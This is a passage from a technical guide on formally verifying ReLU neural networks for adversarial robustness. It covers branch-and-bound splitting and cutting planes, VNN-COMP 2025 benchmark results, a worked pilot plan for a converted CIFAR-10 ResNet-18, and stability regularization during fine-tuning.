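**Split constraints.** After a split, the bound must account for the new condition. If the verifier splits on the first neuron of the example and considers the case x ≤ 0, that neuron outputs 0 and the linear bound becomes −0.05 − 0.25x. Over the original region, its minimum is −0.30 at x = 1, a point this case excludes. β-CROWN, the part of the verifier that handles splits, adds a term βx with β ≥ 0. This term is never positive when x ≤ 0, so the lower bound remains valid. With β = 0.25, the x terms cancel and the bound rises to −0.05.

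**Choice of neuron.** If the verifier keeps the second neuron's old range, splitting on the first neuron leaves a bound of −0.05 in both cases, even with the best β. Splitting on the second neuron finishes the proof. BaBSR, a common scoring rule, uses a quick approximation to estimate the value of each possible split. Filtered smart branching uses these scores to shortlist neurons, then tries splitting on each one and compares the resulting bounds.

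In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked two splits ahead to choose which neuron to split. In α,β-CROWN, they did this for 15 candidate neurons in each of the first five rounds, where a poor choice affects the largest part of the search, then returned to filtered smart branching. The average solving time on problems that needed branching fell by roughly 8% to 22%, depending on the network. In Marabou, which runs on CPUs, lookahead cut the solving time for one hard problem from 538 to 66 seconds but increased it for an easy one from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds.

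One scoring rule for Marabou favors balanced splits. If a split stabilizes p other neurons in one case and q in the other, its score is pq/(p + q + 1). A split that stabilizes five neurons in each case scores about 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine in the first case and one in the second scores about 0.8. The unbalanced split leaves the second case almost as hard as the original problem.

A **cutting plane**, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that tightens the relaxation without removing any solution the verifier still needs to consider. GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a MILP solver and uses them in bound propagation on the GPU. Zhou and colleagues point out that on large networks the MILP solver may return no cuts before the time limit.

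BICCOS derives cuts from subproblems that the verifier has already proved. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for every input that turns neurons 1 and 3 off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, so the binary variables satisfy a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1. This constraint also helps in other parts of the search, including those where the verifier has split on neither neuron. Cuts that involve fewer neurons are more useful, because a cut on two neurons rules out a quarter of all on/off patterns, while a cut on ten rules out about a thousandth. BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons from each cut that were unnecessary for the proof.

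Splits also narrow the ranges of other neurons, but according to *Clip-and-Verify*, existing verifiers usually compute the ranges of hidden neurons once at the start and keep them fixed. Recomputing them from scratch can take 10 seconds per subproblem in a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons.

*Clip-and-Verify* uses the split conditions to shrink the input region, then reuses stored linear formulas to update the neurons' ranges, which takes 0.3 seconds in the same network. In the case x ≤ 0, x now runs from −1 to 0 and the second neuron's pre-activation from −1.5 to −0.5, so that neuron is stable and the bound rises from −0.05 to 0.2. In the case x ≥ 0, its pre-activation runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the narrower triangle also gives 0.2, so splitting on the first neuron now finishes the proof too.

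A stronger version of the method optimizes the bounds of selected neurons directly. It took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a similarly accurate linear-programming solver limited to ten steps. It also reduced the number of subproblems on two benchmarks where the verifier splits the input region instead of the neurons, but only one of them ran faster. On lsnc, the number of subproblems fell from 142 million to 5.3 million and the total time from 115 to 84 seconds. On nn4sys, the number of subproblems halved, but each one took longer, so the total time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

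*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* introduces VeriStable, a verifier that looks for neurons whose sign follows from splits it has already made. After fixing some neurons on or off, it solves linear programs to tighten the bounds on the others. If a neuron's new range no longer crosses zero, the neuron is stable, and VeriStable doesn't split on it in that part of the search. In the small example, the first neuron is always on in the case x ≥ 0.5.

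These savings compound with each split. If every split on a network with 60 unstable neurons stabilizes two more neurons, each branch needs 20 splits instead of 60, and the maximum number of cases falls from about 10¹⁸ to about a million. VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as its predecessor NeuralSAT, but it also added parallel search and restarts, so stabilization accounts for only part of the gain.

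### When MILP is still useful

A MILP solver also uses branch-and-bound internally, usually solving a linear program for each case on ordinary processors. Those linear programs are its main limit. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) found in *E-Globe* that MILP running time grew exponentially with the number of binary variables on image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), constraint-based methods, including MILP, had by then handled networks with up to around a hundred thousand ReLUs. That figure includes stable neurons, which need no binary variables.

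MILP is a good choice when few neurons are unstable, no GPU is available, or the user needs an exact number instead of a yes-or-no answer. One such number is the robustness radius, the distance from an image to the nearest input that changes its label. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) compute it by taking each rival label in turn and minimizing the largest change to any pixel, while requiring the rival's score to match or exceed the correct label's. The radius is the smallest of these results, and the network is robust at every smaller ε.

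Problems close to that radius also test a verifier's arithmetic. When Troxell and colleagues set ε to 99.9% of the exact radius, several verifiers wrongly reported counterexamples, mainly because of numerical tolerances. Running the network on a reported counterexample exposes this kind of error. A wrong claim of robustness is harder to detect. Troxell and colleagues found a bug that produced such claims in one popular verifier, and its developers have since fixed it.

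GPU verifiers avoid solving most linear programs but need memory for every subproblem they process together. If each subproblem stores its own lower and upper bounds for 100,000 neurons in single precision, it takes 0.8 megabytes, so 10,000 subproblems take 8 gigabytes before counting any slopes or multipliers. More memory allows larger batches, but the number of subproblems still grows exponentially.

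### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

Networks with more unstable neurons often also differ in size, training and accuracy, so a simple comparison cannot show that instability makes them harder to verify. In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), Li and Nguyen tested whether it does using ReluSplitter, a tool that adds unstable neurons to a network without changing its output on any input.

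ReluSplitter replaces a stable neuron with two unstable ones and a third that combines them. If the original pre-activation z ranges from 3 to 7, the tool can choose a value inside the range, such as 4.5, and compute

ReLU(ReLU(z − 4.5) − ReLU(4.5 − z) + 4.5).

The difference between the two inner ReLUs is always z − 4.5, so the expression still equals ReLU(z). But both inner pre-activations now cross zero, so under the triangle relaxation the difference between the ReLU outputs can be wrong by up to 0.94 in either direction. The original neuron had no relaxation error.

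Li and Nguyen started with problems that each verifier could solve within one or two minutes. In the first ReLU layer, they split always-on neurons in fully connected networks and all filters in convolutional ones. A control version had the same extra neurons and layers, with settings that added no instability. The table gives verification time as a multiple of the original network's.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Destabilized, median | Destabilized, mean | Destabilized, maximum |
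|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | α,β-CROWN | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 57 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 1.1 | 12.6 | 150 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Marabou | 0.8 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| MNIST, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 66 |
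| MNIST, fully connected | nnenum | 1.6 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 55 |
| Oval21 (convolutional) | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 26 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.8 | 46 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.1 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 186 |
| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 79 |

On the MNIST and Oval21 networks, size explains little of the slowdown. The controls took at most 1.6 times as long as the originals on average, while the destabilized versions took 3 to 13 times as long. Most medians are much lower than the means because many problems were so easy that starting the verifier took most of the time. Harder problems slowed down more, as expected if the number of cases grows exponentially. Time limits also hide part of the slowdown. When Li and Nguyen gave 20 minutes each to 55 Oval21 and SRI ResNet problems that had timed out, only seven finished.

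Two results for α,β-CROWN do not fit this pattern. On SRI ResNet, the control averaged four times the original running time, so that comparison is little evidence of the effect of instability. On ACAS Xu, the extra unstable neurons had almost no effect, probably because these networks have only five inputs and α,β-CROWN usually splits the input region instead of the neurons. The number of unstable neurons is therefore a less useful guide to running time when few inputs vary.

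The experiment supports the claim that instability makes verification harder, but it does not show how much time each unstable neuron adds. Each replacement adds two unstable neurons, but it at most doubles the number of activation patterns that occur, because the two inner ReLUs are never on together. It also loosens the bounds, so the measured times reflect both the looser bounds and the extra splits. VNN-COMP has since adopted the method to make its benchmarks harder, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

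### What the count leaves out

The margin, the smallest gap over the region between the correct label's score and a rival's, can matter as much as the number of unstable neurons. In the network with 20 pairs, the margin equals the constant term, and the proof takes 2,745 cases when the margin is 0.2. Raising it to 2.7 leaves all 40 neurons unstable but reduces the proof to 60 cases. At 5.1, the relaxation proves the property without splits.

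The amount of splitting a verifier needs also depends on which neurons are unstable and how wide their ranges are. In the last hidden layer, a neuron that raises the margin adds no error of its own under the triangle relaxation, because the minimum uses the lower edges of the triangle, which coincide with ReLU. A neuron that lowers the margin with weight −w can add an error of up to w·(−lu)/(u − l). In a network with one hidden layer, the relaxation proves the property without splitting whenever the margin exceeds the sum of these errors. A hundred unstable neurons with small weights or narrow ranges may therefore require less splitting than ten with large weights and wide ranges. In deeper networks the errors also pass through later layers, so the sum is only a rough guide.

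Troxell and colleagues measured several such factors on problems they had built to be provably robust and on two existing benchmarks. One is the effective gradient dimension, roughly the number of input coordinates that strongly affect the margin. It is the average of ‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂² over sampled inputs, where g is the gradient of the margin. The ratio equals r when r coordinates matter equally and the rest don't matter. When the effective gradient dimension was small, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers timed out. Seven of the 30 Oval21 problems had values above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers solved each of those seven.

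Loose bounds can be the main obstacle even when the function is simple. In one construction, the minimum always lies at a corner of the input region and the function's local slope barely varies, yet verifiers slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds loosened. The choice of verifier matters too. On 14 problems with pairs of unstable neurons in which at least one neuron is on for every input, PyRAT solved all 14 in an average of 21 seconds, while Marabou solved two within the ten-minute limit.

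A short trial run can combine several of these factors into an estimate of how many splits the longest branch needs. The user records how far the first lower bound is below zero and divides that by how much the worse of the two cases improves with each split. In the 20-pair network this is 4.8/0.25 = 19.2, or 20 splits. The estimate is rough because later splits may help more or less than early ones, but small early improvements are a bad sign. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which compares a network's outputs on several related inputs, reports that one of its splitting methods did poorly on a CIFAR network with many unstable neurons because each split yielded only a small local improvement.

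## Comparing a converted network with those verifiers have solved

One way to judge a converted network is to compare it with similar networks that complete verifiers have already attempted. VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, publishes results for many kinds of network. Its 2025 benchmark descriptions mention no network that was switched to ReLU from a smooth activation, so any forecast for a converted network is by analogy. The model in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* is too small to be a direct test for image classifiers.

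The comparison is reasonable because a verifier works only from a network's layers and weights, and a ReLU that replaced a GELU is the same function as any other ReLU. Training can still make a network harder or easier to verify, because it affects how many neurons are unstable and how loose the bounds are.

### Results from VNN-COMP 2025

A VNN-COMP problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with one 24-gigabyte GPU and had or tied for the highest score on all six when the organizers allowed for small rounding errors. The third column gives the effective input dimension, which is the number of input values that may vary. Three of the time limits are upper bounds on the average limit, derived from the rule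 that the limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (300 neurons) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 675 s or less | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 1,200 s or less | 17 | 1 | 0 |
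| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 216 s or less | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |

On CIFAR-100, the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of the same 200 problems, nearly twice as many as α,β-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. The organizers counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong when they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in checking counterexamples. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its high count.

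Results also go out of date quickly. The ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 within the 116-second limit. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced that the 2026 competition would follow similar procedures and present its results on 24–25 July. Those newer results are also worth checking when choosing a benchmark for comparison.

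### Why the largest networks can be easy

VGG16 has by far the most parameters in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. But the properties range from changing a single input value to changing all 150,528. VGG16's first layer applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels at 224 by 224 positions, so it has about 3.2 million neurons. Changing one input value affects at most nine positions per filter, or 576 neurons, and the rest of the layer is stable. When only one value changes, the input region is a line, and each of the 576 neurons can switch at most once along it, so the first layer divides the line into at most 577 pieces. Solving such a problem is little evidence that the verifier could handle changes to the whole image.

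The two-level lattice networks have only two inputs. The largest combines 64 linear functions, and many of its 67 million parameters are zero because its designers stacked separate computations into one fully connected network. SobolBox, which samples a network's outputs and cannot give a sound proof, gave the correct answer on all 32 problems. Sampling works well with two inputs but poorly with thousands. Another benchmark includes image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, and α,β-CROWN solved all 21 problems.

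A problem with a high input dimension is not necessarily hard if the radius is small. In MetaRoom, all 5,376 pixel values can vary, but only as much as they would if a camera moved about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned a tiny fraction of a degree. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 MetaRoom problems.

Conversely, small networks can be hard to verify. The largest network in the benchmark made with ReluSplitter, the tool that adds unstable neurons without changing a network's outputs, has 625,000 parameters. The verifier PyRAT solved only 77 of that benchmark's 220 problems, though it solved 14 of the 18 VGG16 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220.

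The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet ResNets are the closest match in the table for a converted image classifier. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and made two choices that affect the results. They trained the networks with CROWN, a bound-propagation method that their verifier builds on. Such training tends to keep the bounds tight. They then left out images for which plain CROWN already gave a proof, which removed most of the easy problems.

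These choices affect the solved share in opposite directions. A converted network without such training will probably have looser bounds, so the 64.5% solved on CIFAR-100 is an optimistic guide. But it understates how α,β-CROWN does on the benchmark's own networks over ordinary images. For example, if plain CROWN settled 60% of all images and α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the rest, the total would be about 86%.

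### How much splitting successful proofs needed

The best comparison would use the number of unstable neurons in solved and unsolved problems, but the competition's tables list parameters and inputs instead. The total number of ReLUs gives an upper bound on the number of unstable neurons, which is useful for small networks. The bound is 300 for ACAS Xu networks and 700 for a benchmark that encodes logic puzzles as networks, in which α,β-CROWN solved all 100 problems. A ResNet has too many ReLUs for the bound to be informative.

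When Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS, the method that turns finished subproblems into cuts, they reported a different measure of difficulty, the average number of subproblems the verifier visited on problems that needed splitting and ended in a proof. Besides the two ResNet benchmarks, they used small convolutional networks, most of them trained adversarially, meaning on images altered to mislead the network. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for the small CIFAR networks, with a limit of 200 seconds per problem.

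The last column of the table converts the subproblem count into a number of neurons. Splitting fully on 10 neurons gives 1,024 cases, so 1,216 subproblems correspond to about 10 neurons.

| Network | No known counterexample | Proved without cuts | Proved with BICCOS | Mean subproblems with BICCOS | Equivalent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 76.5% | 71.0% | 75.5% | 2,858 | 11 |
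| CIFAR, CNN-A-Adv | 50.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% | 9,903 | 13 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Mix | 53.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 15,776 | 14 |
| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 65.0% | 47.5% | 54.5% | 12,783 | 14 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 84.0% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 1,216 | 10 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 78.5% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 874 | 10 |

On average, the successful proofs took about as much work as splitting fully on 10 to 14 neurons. The ResNets almost certainly have far more unstable neurons than that, so the bounds must have been tight enough to complete the proofs without splitting on most of them. The averages leave out the problems that timed out, which probably needed much more splitting.

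Better algorithms have raised these limits only a little. On the CIFAR version of CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS reduced the average number of subproblems from 63,810 to 9,903. Each neuron split can double the number of subproblems, so this sixfold reduction is equivalent to splitting fewer than three fewer neurons. The share of images verified rose from 45.5% to 49.0%.

More time also helps only a little. Proofs on the CIFAR-100 ResNets took 13.6 seconds on average, which suggests roughly 90 subproblems per second. The same calculation gives about 700 for the smaller CNN-B-Adv. These speeds are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because the averages for time and subproblems cover different sets of problems. At 100 subproblems per second, a limit of 100 seconds allows 10,000 subproblems, enough to split about 13 neurons fully. Raising the limit to 1,000 seconds increases that to about 17 neurons.

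Hardware can matter more on some benchmarks than on others. Zhou and colleagues proved 125 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and 140 of the 200 TinyImageNet problems, compared with 100 and 137 in the 2025 competition. Their GPU had four times as much memory as the competition's, which may explain part of the difference. The images may also have differed, because the benchmarks draw them at random.

A MILP solver is not a realistic alternative for networks like these ResNets. When Zhou and colleagues gave CPLEX the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems, it did not finish even the first linear relaxation within 200 seconds, so it never began to branch.

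### Finding the closest benchmark

Parameter counts are a poor way to match networks, and published figures do not even agree. Zhou and colleagues give a range of 5.4 million to over 30 million for their CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, while the competition lists 2.5 to 3.8 million. The following checks are more useful:

1. Count the inputs that may vary. If there are five or fewer, ACAS Xu and the lattice networks are relevant. If thousands vary, only the image benchmarks are a fair comparison.
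2. Compare the radius. The competition's property files contain the lower and upper limit of every input, so one can read the radius from them after allowing for any rescaling of the pixels.
3. Compare the number of ReLU layers and the width of each. The larger CIFAR-100 network has 19 convolutional and 2 linear layers and is almost a standard ResNet-18.
4. Count the unstable neurons in both networks with the same bound-propagation method. The benchmark networks and properties are public, so nobody has to rely on published counts.
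5. Compare the training, which may be ordinary, adversarial or based on bounds.

The fourth check can also show whether the number of unstable neurons predicts success. The competition publishes the result of every problem, so an engineer can compare the counts for problems α,β-CROWN solved with the counts for those it did not. If most solved problems have fewer than 2,000 unstable neurons and most unsolved ones have more than 5,000, α,β-CROWN is unlikely to solve problems on a converted network with 20,000. If the counts for the two groups overlap heavily, they predict success poorly, and the first lower bound on the margin may be a better predictor.

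If the converted network has ten times as many unstable neurons as the benchmark network at the same radius, the verifier will probably prove a smaller share of instances. The share it refutes may be higher or lower, because finding a counterexample does not require tight bounds. The verifier may therefore solve a large share of instances on a network that is easy to attack, even though it can prove almost nothing about that network.

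### Running a pilot

A pilot on the converted network itself is better evidence than any benchmark. A sample of 100 correctly classified images with a limit of 100 seconds each takes at most 2.8 hours. The engineer should draw the images at random and fix the limit beforehand, since choosing easy images or extending promising runs would inflate the result. Each image belongs in one of four groups:

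- proved by the first bounds, without splitting
- proved after splitting
- refuted by a counterexample
- timed out

A verifier's total of solved problems includes both proofs and counterexamples, so the total alone doesn't show how many properties it proved. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems in the main track of VNN-COMP 2025, but 1,082 of those answers (42%) were counterexamples. An image for which the verifier finds a counterexample counts as solved but adds nothing to provable accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

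The ResNet benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can settle, so the first group also has to be left out when comparing the pilot with them. Suppose plain CROWN proves 40 of the 100 images and α,β-CROWN solves 30 of the other 60. Together they solve 70% of the images, but the figure to compare with the CIFAR-100 benchmark is 30 of 60, or 50%.

If the verifier proves 50 images in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 40% to 60%. If it proves none, the true share is probably below 3%. That is usually precise enough to decide whether a longer run is worthwhile.

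For images that time out, the gap between the best lower and upper bounds on the minimum margin is worth recording. The verifier supplies the lower bound, and the margin at any input in the region is an upper bound because the minimum cannot exceed it. If the lower bound is −0.02 and an attack has found no margin below 0.3, more time may well give a proof. If the lower bound is −40, the relaxation is probably too loose for more time to help.

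E-Globe, the verifier by Li and colleagues, narrows this range from both sides. To find an upper bound, it describes each unstable ReLU with two non-negative numbers p and q, where the pre-activation is p − q, the output is p, and p·q = 0. At least one of them must be zero, which reproduces ReLU exactly. Every solution therefore corresponds to a real input, so its margin is a valid upper bound, and a negative margin gives a counterexample. E-Globe can stop once the two bounds are close enough. Li and colleagues classify it as incomplete because it may stop before settling the property, but the remaining range still gives more information than "unknown".

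Counterexamples need to be rerun on the machine that will run the network, because the competition organizers found that rounding can make the same input violate a property on one machine but not on another. A second verifier offers a partial check on proofs. In SoundnessBench, a set of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT wrongly claimed proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its developers built the benchmark.

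### A converted CIFAR-10 classifier

One example is a ResNet-18 that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 93% accuracy after conversion from GELU to ReLU. It was fine-tuned on ordinary images, without robustness training. The property to verify is that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 does not alter the label.

All 3,072 of the converted network's inputs can vary, so ACAS Xu and the lattice networks are not useful comparisons. The CIFAR-100 ResNets are closest in architecture, but they were trained with CROWN's bounds. The small CIFAR networks tested with BICCOS were verified at the same radius, but they are shallower and most were adversarially trained. The converted network had neither kind of training, so the proof rates on both sets are optimistic estimates for it.

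A standard ResNet-18 for images of this size has 17 ReLU layers with about 557,000 ReLUs. If only 1% were unstable, that would be about 5,600 neurons. The successful proofs in the BICCOS experiments took as much work as splitting fully on 10 to 14 unstable neurons. A proof is possible with thousands of unstable neurons, but only if the bounds are tight enough that very few need to be split. There is little reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to produce such tight bounds across 17 layers.

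Counterexamples are more likely for the converted ResNet-18. Even the adversarially trained CNN-B-Adv misclassifies or has a known counterexample for 35% of its images at 2/255, and the figure for the CIFAR version of CNN-A-Adv is 50%. In a competition benchmark that includes networks with ordinary training, 131 of α,β-CROWN's 153 answers were counterexamples. The attack that α,β-CROWN runs first would probably find counterexamples for most of the ResNet-18's images within seconds.

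Suppose a pilot on 100 correctly classified images gives no proofs, 90 counterexamples and 10 timeouts. The solved share is 90%, higher than on either ResNet benchmark, but the proved share is 0%. Running the verifier longer on the 10 timeouts could raise the proved share to at most 10%.

Reducing the radius to 1/255 might give a more mixed result, such as 5 proofs, 55 counterexamples and 40 timeouts. With 93% accuracy, provable accuracy would then be between about 5% and 42%, depending on how the timeouts would end. A longer time limit could be worthwhile in this case, especially for images whose lower bounds are close to zero.

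A radius below 1/255 is pointless for ordinary 8-bit images, because their pixel values are multiples of 1/255 and the only image within that radius is the original. A proof at 0.5/255 would still apply to inputs that can take values between those multiples, such as the output of an earlier processing stage.

Restricting which pixels may change can be more useful than reducing the radius. If the property covers only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, 75 inputs vary instead of 3,072. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels, the patch can affect at most 49 positions per filter, so at most 3,136 of the 65,536 neurons in the first layer can be unstable. The affected area grows in later layers, and another pilot would have to test whether the restriction is enough for a proof. The result would cover only changes inside that patch.

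## Adding stability regularization to conversion fine-tuning

Stability regularization adds a penalty for unstable neurons to a network's training loss. Converting a network to ReLU already requires fine-tuning, so engineers can add the penalty at that step. It can reduce the number of unstable neurons several times over, but it usually lowers accuracy somewhat. It cannot make a false property true, so a network that is easily fooled by small input changes also needs training for robustness.

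### The training objective

Fine-tuning normally minimizes a task loss, such as the cross-entropy between the network's predictions and the correct labels. It can also use a distillation loss, which measures how far the converted network's outputs lie from those of the smooth original. Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the stability penalty in 2018, add one term for every ReLU. For a training input x, the objective becomes

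L(x) + w · Σᵢ [−tanh(1 + uᵢlᵢ)],

where L is the task or distillation loss, lᵢ and uᵢ are the bounds on the pre-activation of neuron i over the input region around x, and w is the weight of the penalty.

The product ul is positive when both bounds have the same sign and negative when the range crosses zero. A function that jumped from one value to another at zero would separate stable from unstable neurons exactly, but it would be flat everywhere else and give gradient descent no direction. The tanh function changes smoothly instead:

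- A stable neuron with l = 0.5 and u = 2 has ul = 1 and adds −tanh(2) ≈ −0.96.
- An unstable neuron with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5 has ul = −0.75 and adds −tanh(0.25) ≈ −0.24.

Training minimizes the total, so it favors weights that make the unstable neuron stable.

The effect is easier to follow in terms of the centre c and half-width r of the neuron's range. Since u = c + r and l = c − r, the product ul equals c² − r², and the slopes of the penalty are

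−2c · sech²(1 + c² − r²) with respect to c, and
2r · sech²(1 + c² − r²) with respect to r,

where sech²(t) = 1 − tanh²(t). Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it pushes the centre away from zero and narrows the range. The unstable neuron above has c = −0.5 and r = 1, which gives slopes of 0.94 and 1.88. Its centre becomes more negative while its range shrinks, and it ends up always off. Most pre-activations in the converted networks that researchers have measured are negative, so the penalty will probably turn more neurons permanently off than permanently on.

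The penalty has little effect on unstable neurons with very narrow ranges. A neuron that ranges from −0.05 to 0.05 adds −0.76, the same to two decimals as one whose range only touches zero. This matters little for a verifier based on relaxations, because the triangle relaxation of such a neuron is wrong by at most 0.025, but a MILP solver still needs a binary variable for it.

The training program has to recompute the bounds at every step and differentiate through them. Xiao and colleagues therefore compute them with interval arithmetic, which consists of matrix multiplications, and use linear programming only in the verifier. The interval bounds misclassify some stable neurons as unstable, so the penalty acts on those too.

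### Region, bounds, weight and timing

The training region should be at least as large as the region in the final proof, since a neuron that is stable at ε = 1/255 may be unstable at 2/255. Larger regions reduce accuracy more, so there is little reason to go far beyond the radius used in the proof.

The type of interval arithmetic can determine whether the penalty works. Xiao and colleagues trained with both the plain version and their improved one, which lets terms cancel across layers. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, the network without the penalty had 198 unstable neurons per image. Training with the penalty reduced this to 108 with improved intervals, but raised it to 217 with plain intervals and slightly lowered provable accuracy, from 86.5% to 85.5%. At ε = 0.1, where the bounds are tighter, plain intervals reduced the count from 278 to 158 and gave the same provable accuracy as improved ones.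 Improved intervals need more memory, so Xiao and colleagues had to cut the batch size from 128 images to 16.

Plain intervals had one advantage on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a test accuracy of 46.2% compared with 40.5% for improved intervals. Their provable accuracy was slightly lower, at 18.9% compared with 20.3%. Trying both is worthwhile when memory allows.

A penalty weight published for one network will not suit a network of a different size, because the penalty is a sum over neurons. Xiao and colleagues used w = 0.00012 at ε = 0.1 for the small MNIST network, which has about 4,800 ReLUs, so the penalty can range from about −0.6 to 0.6. The converted ResNet-18 has about 557,000 ReLUs. With the same weight, its penalty could reach 67, far larger than the task loss, which is about 2.3 for random guessing among ten classes. Dividing the sum by the number of neurons avoids the problem. Without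 that division, a weight of about 0.000001 would give the ResNet-18 the same penalty range as the MNIST network.

Xiao and colleagues tried several regularization weights and, on CIFAR-10, chose 0.001 for perturbations of 2/255 and 0.002 for 8/255, roughly ten times the weights they used on MNIST. For a converted network, each trial should end with a short verification run to measure the share of properties the verifier can prove.

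It seems safe to wait until the converted network has regained its accuracy before adding the penalty. To save time on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues added it only for the last 50 of 250 epochs, and the same late start on MNIST did not change the results significantly. If the network loses accuracy after the penalty begins, the penalty is probably the cause, so the engineer can raise the penalty's weight gradually and stop when accuracy falls too far. But Shvetsov and colleagues fine-tuned their converted classifiers for only one epoch, so a stability phase of 50 epochs may take far more computation than the conversion itself.

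The smooth original usually misclassifies some slightly altered images, and a converted network trained to match it on those images will make the same errors. It is safer to apply the distillation loss only to unaltered images and to train on altered images with the correct labels.

### Results on small robust networks

Xiao and colleagues tested the penalty on convolutional networks with three ReLU layers. They trained all the networks adversarially and gave a MILP verifier 120 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. Each cell in the table gives the result without the penalty and then with it. The ceiling is the share of images that the verifier either proved robust or failed to settle in time, so extra time could not raise provable accuracy above it.

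| Setting | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy | Ceiling | Unstable neurons | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.9% → 98.7% | 91.6% → 94.3% | 94.5% → 94.4% | 278 → 101 | 6.4 s → 0.5 s |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 98.4% → 98.1% | 86.5% → 89.8% | 90.7% → 90.0% | 198 → 108 | 9.4 s → 1.1 s |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 97.8% → 97.3% | 78.0% → 80.7% | 83.8% → 81.7% | 161 → 102 | 11.8 s → 2.8 s |
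| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 64.6% → 61.1% | 45.5% → 45.9% | 50.2% → 47.8% | 360 → 234 | 21.8 s → 13.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 50.7% → 40.5% | 7.1% → 20.3% | 33.5% → 22.7% | 666 → 54 | 82.9 s → 22.3 s |

On MNIST, verification became 4 to 13 times faster, while accuracy fell by less than half a point. A heavier penalty at ε = 0.1 reduced the number of unstable neurons to 16% of the number without a penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but accuracy fell by one point. On CIFAR-10, verification became only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster, and accuracy fell much more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons.

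The ceilings show that the penalty helped mainly by preventing timeouts. At 8/255, the verifier timed out on 26% of images without the penalty and 2.5% with it, so provable accuracy nearly tripled. But the ceiling fell by almost 11 points because the penalized network was wrong or provably not robust on more images. If a faster verifier had proved robustness for half of the images that timed out, the network without the penalty would have matched the other's provable accuracy and kept its ten-point lead in test accuracy. Verifiers have improved a lot since 2018, so an engineer should run a current one on the network before accepting that loss in test accuracy.

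Larger networks gave mixed results. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, using plain intervals, and verified the first 1,000 images. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the verifier settled every image and proved 95.6%. At ε = 0.3, it proved only 59.6%, far below both the ceiling of 83.7% and the smaller network's 80.7%.

### Sparse weights and pruned ReLUs

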